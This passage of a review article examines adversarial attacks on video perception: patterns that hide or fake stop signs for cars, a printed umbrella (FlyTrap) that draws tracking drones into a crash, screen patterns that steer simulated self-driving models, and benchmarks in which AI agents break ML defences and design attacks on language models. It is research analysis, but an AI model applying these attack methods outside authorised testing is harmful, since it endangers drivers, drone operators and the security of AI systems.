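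The conclusion for RP2 and FTE does not depend much on the assumption that frames are independent. However closely the frames are related, an attack's chance of hiding a sign on every stretch of road can't exceed its chance on the stretch where it works least well. If the car has one opportunity to register the sign on each five-metre stretch, this limit is 10% for RP2 and 3.1% for FTE. The limit for SIB is 56.6%, so that attack might still work against a car with memory.

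Memory is a less convincing explanation for the results on the four cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Poor transfer from the public detectors may have mattered more. The low test speed also made the signs easier to detect. At the five miles per hour allowed at the test site, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so it gets many more chances to detect the sign than at 30 miles per hour, when it covers that distance in less than four seconds.

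If a system remembers the signs it detects, an attacker who wants to create a false sign needs only one detection. For patterns transferred between research models, the formulas give SIB a success rate of 64.2% at creating a false stop sign and 12.4% at hiding a real one. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low success rate of 6.67% is not evidence that the cars would resist false signs.

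The tests also measured what the cars displayed, not how they drove. A driver can still see a stop sign that the dashboard omits, and may be the only backup. Wang and colleagues found no evidence in websites or manuals that the brands they tested check the camera's reading of a sign against another source.

### Drones that follow a person

To follow a person, a camera drone uses a tracker that draws a box around them in each frame. The drone keeps its distance by moving so that the box stays the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with a printed umbrella. When the person points the umbrella at the drone, the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern. The smaller box makes the person seem to be moving away, so the drone flies closer.

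An object of length $s$ at distance $d$ appears $fs/d$ pixels long, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. Suppose the umbrella is as long as the person and the tracker's box covers a fraction $r$ of its length. The drone stops when the box is as long as the person was at the original distance $d_0$:

$$r\,\frac{fs}{d} = \frac{fs}{d_0} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = r\,d_0 .$$

If the box covers half the umbrella's length, a drone at 12 metres flies to 6 metres and stops. To pull the drone all the way in, the pattern must make the box cover less and less of the umbrella. Xie and colleagues therefore computed some patterns on simulated views from a series of decreasing distances. Elsewhere in the paper, they define $r$ as a ratio of areas, which makes some of their scores look stronger than they are, because a box with half the area would bring the drone only to 71% of its original distance.

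They first tested the umbrellas on four public trackers whose weights they had. For safety, an operator carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. The patterns computed for decreasing distances brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the others never did. All six patterns also brought the drone within the 9-metre range of a net gun in every trial, but this is less impressive because the trials started at 6 to 12 metres, so some began within that range.

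Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. They counted a flight as a crash if the drone came within half a metre of the person, who could then hit it with the umbrella.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already in range | already in range | 60% |
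| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already in range | already in range | 80% |

The two drones that crashed are very light and follow at close range. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashes because a safeguard outside the tracker checks the state of its tracking.

Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it worked on all three. The other umbrellas failed, which rules out the umbrella alone as the cause. Xie and colleagues had computed the successful pattern, which looks like a standing person, on the public tracker MixFormer without simulating the approach. It scored only 18.2% on average on other public trackers. As with RP2 and the cars, transfer between research models poorly predicted the result on a product.

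The pattern resembles a person, so the attack may not have needed gradients. In digital tests on MixFormer, an ordinary photograph of a person on the umbrella scored 46.3%, and the pattern that later fooled the drones scored 42.0%. The commercial trials used only computed patterns. If a photograph worked equally well in flight, an attacker would not need a surrogate model.

Xie and colleagues used recorded video to test some proposed defences that look for inconsistencies over time. PercepGuard checks whether the tracked box changes shape and position as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the ordinary attack, but in only 2.8% when the pattern also had to produce boxes shaped like a person. VOGUES compares the tracker with an object detector and an estimate of the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. A plain umbrella set it off 66.3% of the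 time, so a drone that relied on VOGUES would often raise false alarms when people carried umbrellas.

Xie and colleagues note that the person with the umbrella could be a stalking victim rather than a criminal. Police and border guards use drones that follow people, but so do stalkers, and a victim could use the attack to capture the drone and identify its pilot.

### Redirecting a simulated car

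Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, attacked driving models that plan a path from camera images and navigation data. The attacker's car, with a screen on its back, drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. Sun and colleagues computed patterns in advance that make the victim steer left, right or straight ahead. During the attack, a camera on the lead car films the victim, and software displays whichever pattern will best correct the victim's course. The attacker does not need the victim's outputs or planned route.

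They ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 39 routes that differ from the victim's intended route at one to three junctions. They report three measures:

- The hijacking success rate is the share of runs in which the victim comes within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination in about ten minutes.
- Route compliance is the furthest distance the victim travels along the attacker's route, as a share of the route's length.
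- Steering compliance is the share of pattern changes after which the victim's steering shifts in the intended direction.

Sun and colleagues attacked SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and TCP, a smaller network with a ResNet-34 image encoder. To test transfer, they computed patterns on one version of TCP and used them on another, both before and after further training.

| Victim | Weights known | Routes | Hijacked | Route compliance | Steering compliance |
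|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | 39 | 34 | 91.4% | 73.3% |
| TCP | Yes | 39 | 34 | 92.9% | 77.9% |
| Other version of TCP | No | 4 | Not reported | 100% | 73–100% |
| Other version, trained further | No | 4 | Not reported | 79–100% | 71–76% |

Sun and colleagues' claim that the transferred patterns achieve 100% route compliance is true of only one of the two targets. On the other, the victim completed 79% of one route and 89% of another, so it probably did not reach the attacker's destination on either. Both targets have the same ResNet-34 encoder design as the surrogate, so the test, which covered four routes, is evidence only of transfer within a model family.

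When the attacker knew the model's weights, the attack became less reliable as the route got longer. On routes with one junction, it hijacked SimLingo 12 times out of 13 and TCP every time. On routes with three junctions, it hijacked each model 10 times out of 13. In a separate test on one route, 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light had no effect on route compliance, but heavy rain and reflections from a low sun weakened the attack.

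Sun and colleagues also put a version of the LGS patch filter in front of TCP. Hijacks fell from 13 out of 14 to 9 out of 14, but in four of the five failed attacks the car still completed at least 98% of the attacker's route, so the filter did little to stop it from going the wrong way.

The simulated tests lack a control in which the lead car's screen is blank. A model that has learned to follow traffic might drift after the car in front even without a pattern, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the patterns. A small physical trial included this control, using a toy car that ran TCP indoors. The car steered almost straight without a pattern. When a phone on the car ahead showed the "left" pattern, it turned left by an average of 20.5 degrees, and with the "right" pattern it turned right by 10 to 13 degrees. The trial had no destination to change, so it tested the steering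 effect but not the hijack.

A commercial robotaxi would have more protection than these models. Sun and colleagues suggest checking the camera against maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Simply comparing the car's position with its planned route would reveal a wrong turn at a junction, even if the system did not recognise the pattern. The hijack would then succeed only if neither the software nor a remote operator responded.

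### What real attackers do

Simple attacks on commercial video services appeared soon after the services did. *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017) describes a query-only attack on a Google service that labels the contents of videos. The attack worked consistently across different videos and images. An uploader could, for example, add images of some event to an unrelated video, and the service would wrongly suggest the video to people searching for that event. *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017) also tested modified videos on the service, through its website in April 2017. These results apply to the service as it was then, not to the video language models that companies now sell.

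In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues drew on discussions between industry and universities to argue that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group for the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detectors, and adds that the most practical attacks on these detectors are blind changes that need neither the model nor queries to it. This evidence comes from computer security, but the Google attack and the human-shaped umbrella suggest that simple methods can also work on video.

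One reply is that an attacker can often find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes that a real attacker would try random changes and keep the best ones, instead of using the gradient-guided changes in its own tests. If so, a gradient attack is still a useful test for developers because it quickly finds weaknesses that an attacker could eventually find by random search.

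Another reply is that attackers can often get the weights. Many trackers and video encoders are public, and private ones could leak. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy a drone and reverse-engineer its tracker. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues wrote that no effective method exists for reverse-engineering commercial sign readers in general. The two papers share four authors. Extraction may be easier for some products than for others, but neither group extracted a model. Their successful attacks on products all used patterns computed on public models.

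A survey of attackers' methods could also miss gradients that someone else computed, such as the designer of a ready-made umbrella.

None of the studies discussed here documents a malicious adversarial attack on a video perception system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of the paper's categories, academic work that attacks real products without malice, also fits the tests on Google's service, the cars and the drones. The lack of known cases suggests that malicious attacks are rare or unprofitable, but it is weak evidence that they never happen, because a driver whose car misses a stop sign would probably blame the software rather than an attack, and a moderation service may never discover a video that it failed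 to flag.

### AI agents as attackers' tools

AI agents could enable more attackers to compute gradients if a lack of specialist skill is what stops most of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can write a program that defeats a defence for image classifiers, given the defence's code and the paper about it. The test includes 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a course for students. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the research defences.

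In the conference version later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two did almost equally well on the exercises, so the newer model's advantage was mainly in dealing with untidy research code. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so current agents would probably break at least 37% of the research defences.

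Agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 published methods.

Neither study covers video, but much of the work in attacking video defences is similar. When researchers attacked the LGS filter on FlowNetC, plain gradient descent had almost no effect, but small signed steps succeeded. An agent can try many such variations with little effort, so a video defence that survives only because attacks are hard to tune is now less safe.

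Agents reduce the skill an attacker needs more than they reduce the access required. *AutoAdvExBench* gives agents the defence's full code, whereas Wang and colleagues had to attack the cars without such access, and 28 of their 30 combinations failed. The benchmark does not measure how well agents can design patterns that transfer to a closed product.
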